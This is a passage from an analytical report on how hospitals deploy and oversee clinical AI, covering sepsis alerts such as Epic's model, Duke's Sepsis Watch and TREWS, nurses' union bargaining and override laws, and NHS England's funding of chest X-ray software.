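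The tool's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors had shown any suspicion of sepsis. For the cases it caught, its typical lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at one health system to about seven at another.

The model score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more alerts. Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in the first hour, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan had already developed by then. Staff who want near-term warnings would also have to handle many more alerts, 21 to 35 for each patient found who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues point out that silencing repeat alerts reduces their number but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. They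 recorded deaths but did not test whether the model prevented any. All four health systems had also tuned the model locally beforehand, so the results don't show how it performs without local tuning.

In 2024, before deciding whether to use the new version, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested it on its own patients, a step called local validation. The hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues found that at one reasonable threshold the tool caught 82% of cases, and staff would have assessed 8.7 patients for each one who had sepsis. They also compared the scores from the same 198,494 visits with three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of patients with sepsis was 5,832 under one definition and 2,366 under another, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Two hospitals can therefore correctly report quite different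 accuracy for the same software. When the researchers excluded scores recorded after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, a larger drop than in the four health systems.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch. In 2016 its leaders brought together clinicians, data scientists and administrators, who developed the model and the clinical workflow around it at the same time. Although the tool was local, its rollout was top-down, because hospital leaders started the project and the emergency doctors who would receive the warnings did not each decide whether to take part.

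*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes the model, which was trained on 42,000 hospital stays and estimates the chance that a patient will meet Duke's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. Under that broad definition, more than 20% of adults admitted through the emergency department develop sepsis, compared with 7% of hospital stays in the 2021 Michigan study. Alerts for a more common condition are more likely to be correct, so this difference alone gives a tool at Duke an advantage.

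The alert did not go to the doctor. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe a process with a nurse in the middle:

1. The software updated each emergency patient's risk every hour and listed the patients in a web application.
2. A nurse from the rapid response team, which goes to patients anywhere in the hospital who are getting worse, watched the list and looked through the records of those at high risk.
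3. The nurse telephoned the emergency doctor responsible for the patient.
4. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis.
5. If so, the nurse kept track of whether the blood cultures, antibiotics and other steps happened on time.

The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a six-month pilot in which about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and about seven more were at high risk. One nurse can manage that many phone calls in a day.

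The calls were awkward because a nurse in another part of the hospital was ringing a doctor about a patient the nurse had never seen, to raise a diagnosis the doctor had not made. *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 study of the programme by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins for the research institute Data & Society, describes how the nurses made the calls acceptable. They read the chart first so that they could offer a clinical reason as well as a score, and they learned when to ring and how to put things to particular doctors. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, meaning the work of mending the disruption that a new tool causes. Duke's designers had planned the phone call, but the nurses largely worked out for themselves how to make it succeed.

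These habits amount to an oversight norm in which a person with time for the task checked each warning against the record before it interrupted anyone, and the doctor who could examine the patient made the final decision. The norm is fragile because it depends on particular nurses and on the hospital continuing to pay them for the work. The pilot is good evidence that a hospital can run this kind of service reliably, but much weaker evidence that the service saves lives, because Duke did not assign patients to it at random.

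### TREWS and the alerts that waited

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which hospitals in the Hopkins system used from 2017. It has the best-known mortality result of any sepsis alert. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for other differences, their mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

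The study doesn't establish that TREWS cuts sepsis deaths by 18%, though news reports often shorten its finding to that claim. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with the tool and hospitals without it. Response speed also wasn't randomized. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may wait because the team is small or overwhelmed, and an overwhelmed team could give worse care with or without the alert.

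Suppose, for example, that 10% of sepsis patients die on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones, and that the alert has no effect. Staff answer 80 of 100 alerts quickly on quiet shifts and 20 of 100 on busy ones. Of the 100 patients whose alerts get quick answers, 12 die (8 on quiet shifts and 4 on busy ones). Of the 100 whose alerts get slow answers, 18 die (2 on quiet shifts and 16 on busy ones). Quick answers appear to cut deaths by a third, even though the alert did nothing.

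The researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could and claim only an association, though the true effect could still be substantial. They could adjust only for what the records contain, and it is hard to tell from a record how stretched a team was on a given night. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but the researchers observed what staff did and randomised nobody.

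The response rate is more remarkable, I think, than the mortality figure, and easier to trust.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, and for 73% within three hours. These clinicians were the doctors and nurses already treating the patients. With most such systems, users respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, or the hospital needs dedicated staff.

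Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 of those clinicians at a 285-bed community hospital. Management had replaced an older alert, which one doctor called "irritating", and this made TREWS look better by comparison. But the developers had also changed the tool in response to complaints. Doctors distrusted warnings about patients who did not yet look ill, so at this hospital TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ trouble. This lost some of the early warning but gave doctors alerts they could check at the bedside. None of the clinicians fully understood the model, and this didn't bother them much. They trusted it because they had watched it work or because a colleague vouched for it.

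The interviewed clinicians regarded the diagnosis as their own responsibility, though several worried that others would come to rely on the tool and stop assessing patients properly. The interviews can't show whether that happened, because nobody tested the clinicians with the alert switched off. All the interviewees also used a well-liked system at one hospital, and the researchers' affiliations include Bayesian Health, which now sells the technology.

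### The version that regulators tested

On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a Bayesian Health device derived from TREWS. The company's summary, which Innolitics' *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc* (2026) reproduces, describes a test on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. The device detected 185 of 233 sepsis cases (79.4%). The company missed its goal of showing at least 80% with statistical confidence, but the FDA cleared the device on its overall performance.

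The device raised 1,895 flags, of which 221, or one in 8.6, were true. In the earlier Hopkins study, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Those clinicians had just seen the alert, whereas in the FDA test doctors reviewed possible cases afterwards, and a flag counted as true only if it came close to the onset of sepsis. The FDA test was stricter and is probably the better guide to how often a flag is right. It shows little about how early the device flags sepsis, because flags shortly after onset also counted.

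Counting each patient once puts the device on the same footing as the Epic models:

| Model and setting | Share of sepsis cases caught | Patients flagged per true case |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 33% | 8.3 |
| Epic, second version, four health systems, 2023–25 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 4 to 8 |
| Epic, second version, Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 82% | 8.7 |
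| Bayesian Health device, four hospitals | 79% | 5.2 |

The studies used different definitions of sepsis, so small differences in the last column mean little. The newer models catch far more cases than Epic's first model, but for each true case they catch, they still flag several patients who don't have sepsis. This is partly because few patients have it. Only 3% of the visits in the Bayesian Health test involved sepsis, so although the device wrongly flagged 10.5% of the other patients, those 784 people far outnumbered the 185 with sepsis it caught.

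### Local origin or the work around the alert?

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts Epic's first model with TREWS and gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, though it acknowledges other differences between the systems. The comparison is imperfect because its evidence on Epic is mostly about accuracy, while its evidence on TREWS is about what happened after staff responded to alerts.

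A more useful comparison is between hospitals that used the same vendor's model but involved different staff. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, tested the first version of Epic's model in a randomised study in its emergency department, which Healthcare IT News covered in 2021 in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so someone who could prepare the antibiotics knew about the case at once. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner. A mediocre model can apparently help when the right person receives the warning. Sepsis may also have been easier to predict in MetroHealth's patients, since the second version of the model performed best there of the four health systems.

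Local control does not prevent excessive alerts, however. At Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, a sepsis team chose the alert threshold for the intensive care unit after extensive preparation. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that the alert still went off more than twice as often as the team wanted, frequently after staff had already recognised the illness. Routine breathing treatments triggered about 15% of the alerts.

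COMPOSER, another university-built system, sent its alerts to nurses first, as Sepsis Watch did. The nurses passed about 55% of them on to doctors. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* links the system to faster antibiotics and a fall in deaths, but the study compared periods before and after the launch, so it has the same weakness as the order-entry studies. A trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients gives stronger evidence, but on the narrower question of how quickly patients got antibiotics. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the trial had antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, against about 60% with usual care. Faster antibiotics should save some lives, but this result doesn't show how many.

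On balance, the work around the alert seems to matter more than who wrote the software. Somebody seems to need to decide who gets the warning, give that person time to check it, and change the tool when users complain. This need not take extra staff, since TREWS worked without a nurse on the telephone. Local teams may do this work more often because the people who built the tool are nearby and want it to succeed. A hospital that buys a model can do the same, but the purchase doesn't oblige it to, and some nurses have objected to alerts that arrived without such arrangements.

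Accuracy still sets a limit, because a nurse's phone call could not have helped the two-thirds of Michigan's sepsis patients whom Epic's first model never flagged. A trial could fairly cheaply separate the effect of the model from the effect of who responds to it, by giving every ward the same model and randomising who receives the alert. Financial incentives currently favour the software. In September 2026 Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, had approved an add-on payment for its device. Hospitals receive the payment for using the device, whether or not they have staff free to respond to its alerts.

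## Nurses bargaining over AI that management chose

Nurses receive many of the alerts from the software hospitals buy, but they seldom choose that software. Most also cannot take their patients elsewhere, as some of the doctors at Cedars-Sinai could. Nurses who belong to a union can object through collective bargaining, in which the union and the employer negotiate a binding contract on pay and working conditions. In the past few years, American nurses' unions have begun to bargain over AI.

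### The tools and the complaints

Patient acuity scores use the electronic record to estimate how ill each patient is and how much nursing the patient needs, and managers use them to decide how many nurses a ward gets. Deterioration alerts, such as sepsis alerts, warn that a patient may be getting worse. Automated handover notes summarise a patient for the nurse on the next shift. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Castillo, 2023), which the head of a nurses' union submitted to US senators, also lists remote monitoring, nursing by video and platforms that assign shifts.

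A nurse who disagrees with an acuity score cannot fix the problem at the bedside. National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) describes a hospital that had used an acuity system called Clairvia for about six months. Nurses there noticed cuts in the hours of resource nurses, who help colleagues across a ward. The nurses objected that emergency patients arrive in the middle of a shift, and managers replied that they would staff only for the patients present at that moment.

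The scores also depend on nurses entering information promptly. A nurse with an unstable patient may put off charting for two hours, and meanwhile the software uses earlier entries, from when the patient was more stable. The score is then likely to be too low when the ward needs more help.

National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 registered nurses and members about AI tools between 18 January and 4 March 2024 (Advisory Board, 2024). Half said their employers used algorithms to work out acuity, and 69% of that half, about 800 nurses or a third of all respondents, said their own assessments differed from the computer's. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI* adds that 12% had AI-assisted handovers, and that 49% of those nurses, only about 135 people, reported a mismatch with their own view. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are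 setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that 29% could not override the software with their own judgement.

Only about 1% of the union's 225,000 members responded, and nurses with a grievance against a tool had more reason to answer. The union also has an interest in the result. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, reports that the union wants hospitals to hire more nurses and is campaigning for legal staffing ratios, while one company offers a virtual nurse for $9 an hour, compared with roughly $40 for a human nurse. The survey is good evidence that many nurses distrust these scores, but it can't reliably show how common that distrust is.

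McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI* reports more favorable views from an American Nurses Foundation survey, also from March 2024. Between 63% and 70% of nurses rated each of eight uses of AI "very helpful". The share who called a use "very risky" ranged from 18% for improving productivity to 38% for diagnosis and decision support. McKinsey, a consultancy, has an interest in this result. The two surveys may not conflict, since a nurse can welcome help with medication and still think the staffing score is wrong.

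### Who is right when they disagree?

The union's survey shows that nurses and the software disagreed, but not which was right. To find out, researchers would have to record the software's score and the nurse's view of the same patients, then check how much care those patients needed. Few independent studies have done this.

UCLA Health does part of this for its own acuity tool, which it introduced in 2021. Each year its nurses rate their patients, and the hospital compares the ratings with the tool's scores. It had collected 15,000 responses by 2024, according to UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool*. Other hospitals could copy this sensible arrangement, but it has limits. UCLA Health is checking its own product, and the comparison can't show when the nurses are mistaken because it treats their opinion as the standard.

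For alerts, the nearest figure comes from COMPOSER, the university-built sepsis system. Nurses using it passed about 55% of its alerts to doctors. This shows that nurses use their judgement when a hospital asks them to, but not that they held back the right alerts. Even the share of overrides that are correct can mislead, because when most alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses every one will usually be right but will miss every patient who has sepsis.

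### What New York's nurses signed

On 12 January 2026, members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), an affiliate of National Nurses United, went on strike at several of New York City's large private hospitals. Some picketers carried signs about AI. Before the strike, Pat Kane, the union's executive director, had called having a "real nurse" at the bedside, rather than AI, a core part of its bargaining platform in the city. Kane pointed to a contract at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital that lets nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it, the first of its kind for nurses in the state.

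Pay, staffing and health benefits were bigger demands than AI. Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, says the nurses first asked for raises of 30% and accepted about 12% over three years. Schreiber writes for a socialist website that is hostile to the union, but quotes the contract's AI clause directly.

Nurses at Montefiore and the Mount Sinai hospitals ratified their contracts on 11 February, according to NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026). Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian voted down a first offer and held out until 21 February, the 41st day. Armstrong & Getty's *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike* (2026) and later reports on the contracts give these terms:

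| Hospital | Notice of new tools | Meetings with the union | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montefiore | None reported | If AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care | Nurses may override AI decisions about care |
| Mount Sinai | Before new technology that affects nursing practice | None reported | None reported in the contract |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | None reported | If AI "directly causes" a cut in staff | Nurses who disagree with AI may use their clinical judgement |

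None of the reported terms expressly protects a nurse from discipline for overriding the software. A nurse disciplined for doing so would have to argue that the right to override implies this protection.

The hospitals probably gave up little by agreeing to the override clauses. Ten months before the strike, Mount Sinai's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) already required that users be able to override any decision an AI tool made. A contract clause still protects nurses better than a policy, because management can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. But the right also depends on the software. If a program doesn't let nurses change a score, they may have nowhere to record their disagreement.

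### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

The first test of the new language came within months, over job cuts. Twelve Montefiore nurses worked in utilization review, reading patients' charts and making the case to insurers that the care was necessary. On 28 May the hospital wrote to tell them that their positions would end in 45 days. Marilyn Shuler, a nurse for 39 years, told the Bronx Times for its article *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* that the unit's workflow had changed without explanation soon after the strike. The nurses had raised this through their union representatives and heard nothing for about a month, until the layoff notices came.

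The work went to Datavant, a health data company. Montefiore's contract requires it to meet with the union "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing (Hughes, 2026, *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*). The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, because no such meeting had taken place. Montefiore told the Bronx Times that the tool was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Its executives also say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply.

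The nurses have since filed a second grievance because they suspect that managers are now doing work the contract reserves for union members, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). If they are right, AI did not replace all of the nurses' work, which would help the second grievance but might weaken the first.

The wording of the clause has a lot to do with this. The duty to meet begins only when AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care, so the union has to show both that the product is AI and that it had one of those effects. If the hospital never asks its vendor how the product works, both points remain in doubt. Under Mount Sinai's clause, the union doesn't have to show that a product is AI, because the clause covers new technology of any kind. It also applies before the tool arrives. 1199SEIU's *Technology, Artificial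 Intelligence, and Automation* (2025), a bargaining proposal at Kaleida Health, would have given the unions access to staff who understood the technology. That would not have been enough at Montefiore if nobody there understood it. A stronger clause would require the hospital to get a description of the product from the vendor before signing.

Even if the union wins on every point, the clause as reported requires only a meeting. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Shuler went further, asking the hospital to stop the layoffs and "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". The second request is an oversight norm because it specifies who checks the output, and the reported contract terms include no such norm.

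### Kaiser argues over "inception"

Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health system with more than 240,000 employees, took a less combative approach. In 2025 it set up a group of 17 management and 17 union representatives to negotiate an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the sessions and described them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Their account is sympathetic, as Kochan had presented ideas to both sides beforehand and both sides could comment on the draft.

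The longest argument was about when workers should get involved in AI projects. The unions wanted a say from "inception", meaning from the decision about what problem a tool should solve. Managers doubted that this was practical, and some thought the earliest realistic point was when planning how to introduce a tool already chosen. One manager warned that using the word would lead to grievances, because ideas and pilots start all over the organisation and nobody could prove that workers had joined early enough. The unions also asked for an inventory of the AI already in use. Managers replied that this might not be feasible, a milder version of the difficulty Montefiore had with Datavant.

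The two sides also disagreed over the word "override". Managers argued that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions, so their licences protect their authority to reject an algorithm's advice. Union members asked about staff without licences, whose experience might also give them good reason to reject it. They agreed that AI should complement clinical judgement and professional practice "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", which leaves open when intervention is appropriate.

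The agreement creates a task force of five union and five management members that hears about planned tools and makes recommendations but cannot veto a tool. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the opening statement of principles sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Kaiser's unions therefore got a regular place in the discussion earlier than New York's nurses did, but with weaker rules to enforce. The arrangement survived two strikes over pay, and in March 2026 the parties added it to each local contract.

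At the other extreme, the 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina bars AI that the union has not approved, according to National Nurses United. The union and the hospital settled the contract during Hurricane Helene, when the hospital had no power for several days and nurses were charting on paper. Hannah Drummond, the chief nurse representative, told Healthcare Brew that relying on generative AI would have been disastrous that week. Her point is a reason for nurses to keep up their skills, whether they or management choose the tools.

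### The case for leaving it to management

Kaiser's managers stressed speed most. AI changes quickly, and they feared that slow decisions would hold back patient care and leave the organisation behind its competitors. They also wanted consistency, because a system used across many hospitals is hard to run if each unit picks its own tools. A common score also has clinical appeal because it applies the same rule however busy the ward is, whereas nurses differ in experience and in how readily they call for help.

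The argument against delaying a launch to negotiate is stronger when a tool has measured benefits. Kaiser estimates that its Advance Alert system, which warns when a hospital patient is deteriorating, saves about 500 lives a year, according to 404 Media's coverage of a nurses' protest. If that is right, negotiating for six months before the launch would have led to about 250 more deaths. The estimate deserves serious consideration even though Kaiser has an interest in it.

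The same calculation gives a different result for a bad tool. Epic's first sepsis model, which many hospitals switched on without testing, missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A six-month delay there would have done patients little harm and might have exposed the problem. The value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses it to test the tool, so a union that can block a product but doesn't ask for local validation gets the drawbacks of a delay without most of the benefit. Kaiser's union members made the more modest claim that early involvement speeds things up because staff find design flaws before launch. That seems plausible, and some managers accepted it, but the case study includes no figures to test it.

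### Enforceable, but thin

Bargaining gives nurses a written rule that an outsider can enforce, which most other users of the tools lack. But enforcement can be slow. Schreiber reports that an arbitrator awarded nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian about $400,000 for understaffing, and that the hospital appealed and withheld payment. At Montefiore, the positions were due to end on 12 July, and the union was still pursuing its grievance in December.

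The reported clauses let a nurse reject the software's advice, but they don't specify who checks an output, how long that person has, or where errors are reported, which an oversight norm also has to cover. The nurses at Duke who telephoned doctors about sepsis had worked all this out, but they had no written guarantee that their arrangement would last. A contract could guarantee such an arrangement if its writers knew the work in that much detail. Staffing clauses may do more for oversight than AI clauses, since a nurse with too many patients has no time to question a score.

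Timing also limits bargaining, because contracts run for years and managers buy software between negotiations. The right of review at South Shore applies before a tool is introduced, but the New York clauses on job losses apply only afterwards. These protections don't cover nurses without a union unless managers extend the same rules to everyone.

### Laws that protect an override

Legislation could reach those nurses. In 2026 California's legislature considered AB 2575, a bill that the California Nurses Association co-sponsored. An analysis for the California Legislature sets out its main provisions:

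- Workers who provide direct patient care may override clinical decision support when, in their judgement and within their scope of practice, that is appropriate for the patient.
- Employers may not retaliate against a worker based solely on an override, or solely on reliance on the software, and the worker can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.
- A developer or hospital that a patient sues may not defend itself by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the output.

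This is the explicit protection from discipline that the reported New York terms lack. One critic told Capitol Weekly that it would shield a clinician whose override harmed a patient. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that nurses must still meet the standard of care. The word "solely" supports her reading, since an employer could still discipline a nurse for careless work. But it also weakens the protection, because a manager who wants to punish an override can usually find a second reason.

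Protecting nurses when they rely on the tool, as well as when they override it, is fair if the hospital told them to use it, and it removes a reason to follow the software out of fear. It may also weaken their incentive to check the software. The third provision partly makes up for this by leaving more of the legal risk with developers and hospitals, which are better placed than a single nurse to find out how often the software is wrong.

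Other proposals deal with staffing or with hospitals' own rules. Illinois bill *HB4804* would prohibit staffing, triage and discharge decisions that rely solely on AI. This would address the complaint about acuity scores more directly than any right to override AI at the bedside. The federal *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require health care organisations to adopt a policy that lets professionals override AI in a timely manner. The Senate referred it to committee.

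## Radiology AI in England under national funding and local rules

American nurses bargain over AI one employer at a time, whereas England's National Health Service (NHS) could in principle decide how AI is used in all its hospitals. In radiology, national bodies have paid for AI software but left most decisions about its use to trusts, the local organisations that run NHS hospitals. Each trust has its own managers, computer systems and safety procedures.

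In 2020 the government fully funded software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Doctors must quickly find out whether a clot or a bleed caused a stroke, because clot-dissolving drugs can make a bleed worse. But funding the software did not guarantee that staff would use it. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed a British radiologist who said that practitioners had been biased against a stroke algorithm because nobody had involved them before it arrived, and that some had turned it off. This is one person's account, so it can't show how often this happened.

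### What the AI Diagnostic Fund left open

In June 2023 NHS England, which runs the health service, announced the AI Diagnostic Fund. It provided £21 million for software that reads chest X-rays and chest CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. English hospitals take more than 600,000 chest X-rays a month, according to NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund*. The money went to 12 imaging networks, groups of trusts that cooperate on scanning. The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, so the funding averaged about £320,000 per trust.

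Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, describe how the decisions were divided:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which suppliers could bid | A national purchasing framework, in effect an approved list |
| Which product to buy | A panel in each network, for all its trusts |
| Who signed the contract | One lead trust in some networks, every trust in others |
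| Safety and data approvals, computer connections, training | Each trust |
| Whether to accept the software's finding | The radiologist or radiographer reading the image |

A trust that joined therefore had to take its network's product, even if its clinicians already knew and preferred another supplier. Sixteen suppliers bid in the ten networks the researchers studied, and only two won contracts. The panels had trouble telling the bids apart. Some members doubted their own knowledge of AI, and others received so much technical paperwork that they risked missing important details.

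The networks also used the products differently. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, found that nine of the ten networks chose software for X-rays and one for CT scans. Five also wanted the software to spot misplaced feeding or breathing tubes. In seven networks, radiologists and radiographers would see the results, while in another every clinician would. Two had no plans to tell patients about the AI.

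The networks had one common oversight norm, at least on paper. The person reading the image had to reach a judgement before looking at the software's output, and the human judgement took precedence. This order should reduce automation bias. But eight of the ten networks also planned to use the software to move suspicious images up the queue. A radiologist who opens an X-ray from the top of that queue can already guess that the software flagged it, so the first reading isn't fully independent.

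### Contracts up to ten months late

Between March and September 2024, Ramsay and colleagues interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. They covered 10 of the 12 networks and looked more closely at six trusts in three of them. One of the two networks that did not take part was having serious difficulty introducing the software and had no time for the study, so the study probably understates the problems.

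NHS England expected networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and trusts to start using the software that December. The three networks that the researchers followed most closely signed four, six and ten months late, in March, May and September 2024. The first trusts went live in spring 2024. The software was running in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start.

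Much of the delay came from dividing decisions between networks and trusts. Networks could choose a product but could not sign contracts for their trusts. Each trust then ran its own safety and data checks, often on its own forms, and some of the committees responsible met infrequently. Staff usually had to connect the software to each trust's image archive separately, though one network avoided this because its trusts already shared a system. Suppliers that lost the bidding also questioned the results in every network, and some alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The rollout also ran into winter, when staff had the least time to introduce AI because of the same pressure that made it attractive.

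Some trusts used the delay to learn what the software got wrong, by running it on old images or in "shadow mode", where it analyses new images without affecting patients' care. But much of the delay went on contracts and repeated paperwork, which didn't help identify the software's errors.

### Worries before launch, goodwill afterwards

Before the launch, some senior clinicians worried that AI would make decisions without them, and asked who would be responsible for a missed condition. The training covered how to use the software but not these concerns. Many other staff had too much clinical work to take part.

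Hospitals can make this worse by trying to protect doctors' time. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, drew on interviews with 55 people in four European countries and found that hospitals sometimes left clinicians out of early planning to spare them the work. Some of the resulting tools didn't meet everyday needs. Interviewees also linked a project's priorities to whoever started it, with clinicians tending to stress quality and safety while managers put more weight on efficiency and cost. The detailed analysis used interviews from only one German centre, so these findings are suggestive at most.

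In England the early worries did not turn into resistance. Angus Ramsay, who led the evaluation of the Fund, said he was most surprised in its second phase by how positively staff viewed the tools. Staff valued the reassurance of a second opinion, according to Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). These staff may have been more enthusiastic than average, because the researchers looked for trusts that were already using the software and were willing to take part. The study plan, set out in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025), also required the three trusts studied in depth to be likely to provide usable data.

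### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

The best evidence on waiting times comes from a randomised trial at five English trusts, separate from the evaluation of the Fund. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. The software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue on randomly chosen days and left the order unchanged on the others. Staff could see its findings on all days, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering.

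| Median time from X-ray to | Software reordered the queue | Usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ. The 13 hours saved were about 1% of a 46-day wait, and patients still had to wait for a CT scan and a specialist appointment after the report. Nick Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London trust that employs him, that "the NHS system simply could not respond at the same pace".

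The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Only 558 patients had lung cancer, and the confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The interval for time to CT is based on far more patients and is narrower, from 7% shorter to 2% longer. A smaller earlier study by some of the same researchers found a much larger effect from changing what happened after the X-ray. Radiographers read each image immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

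Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise X-rays from primary care. Most of the Fund's networks had chosen software partly for that purpose before the result was available. The conclusion doesn't cover X-rays from emergency departments or hospital wards, which some networks included. It also doesn't show whether a second opinion from AI helps radiologists, since both groups had one.

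The Fund's own evaluation had similar findings on health. Where the researchers could measure it, the software had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. The other 10% stayed in the ordinary queue, where they could wait longer as other images moved ahead of them. Some trusts followed up more patients after the launch and some fewer, and the researchers could not say why. They judged the software cost-effective because overall costs fell slightly and health improved, though only negligibly. They compared each service with the period just before the launch, so, as in the order-entry studies, it is unclear whether the software caused the changes.

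In June 2026 ministers nevertheless presented the tools as proven. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* credits them with helping radiologists analyse scans in an average of four days, against eight days previously "for the most complex cases". The figure comes from 25 trusts, according to LBC, a British radio station. As worded, it may compare an average for all scans with a figure for difficult cases only. Even if the comparison is fair, the randomised trial had already shown that AI could speed up this step without bringing diagnosis forward. A quicker all-clear still spares people some anxious days, and that benefit is better supported than earlier diagnosis.

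### When the radiologist and the software disagree

In the trial, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total, which is about 1,600 a month across five trusts. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 81%. Many were false alarms. The software marked a possible nodule (a small spot that can be an early cancer) on about 7,100 of the disputed X-rays, and the review upheld about 1,300 of these.

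Radiologists therefore had good reason to overrule the software most of the time, but it sometimes detected something they had missed. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal and the software marked as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. The software may have marked something other than the tumour in some of these cases. In another 22 patients, only the radiologist found an abnormality, and the median was 50 days. Routinely dismissing the software's findings risks harming patients, as it does with sepsis alerts.

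Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) conducted 34 interviews with staff at the same five trusts for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. Staff liked having a second pair of eyes, particularly when a phone call interrupted them halfway through an image. They also expected false alarms to lead to more CT scans. One radiologist complained that the software could only report "there's a blob there", whereas a person also considers the patient's age and clinical history. Staff did not know who would be liable if the AI contributed to a mistake.

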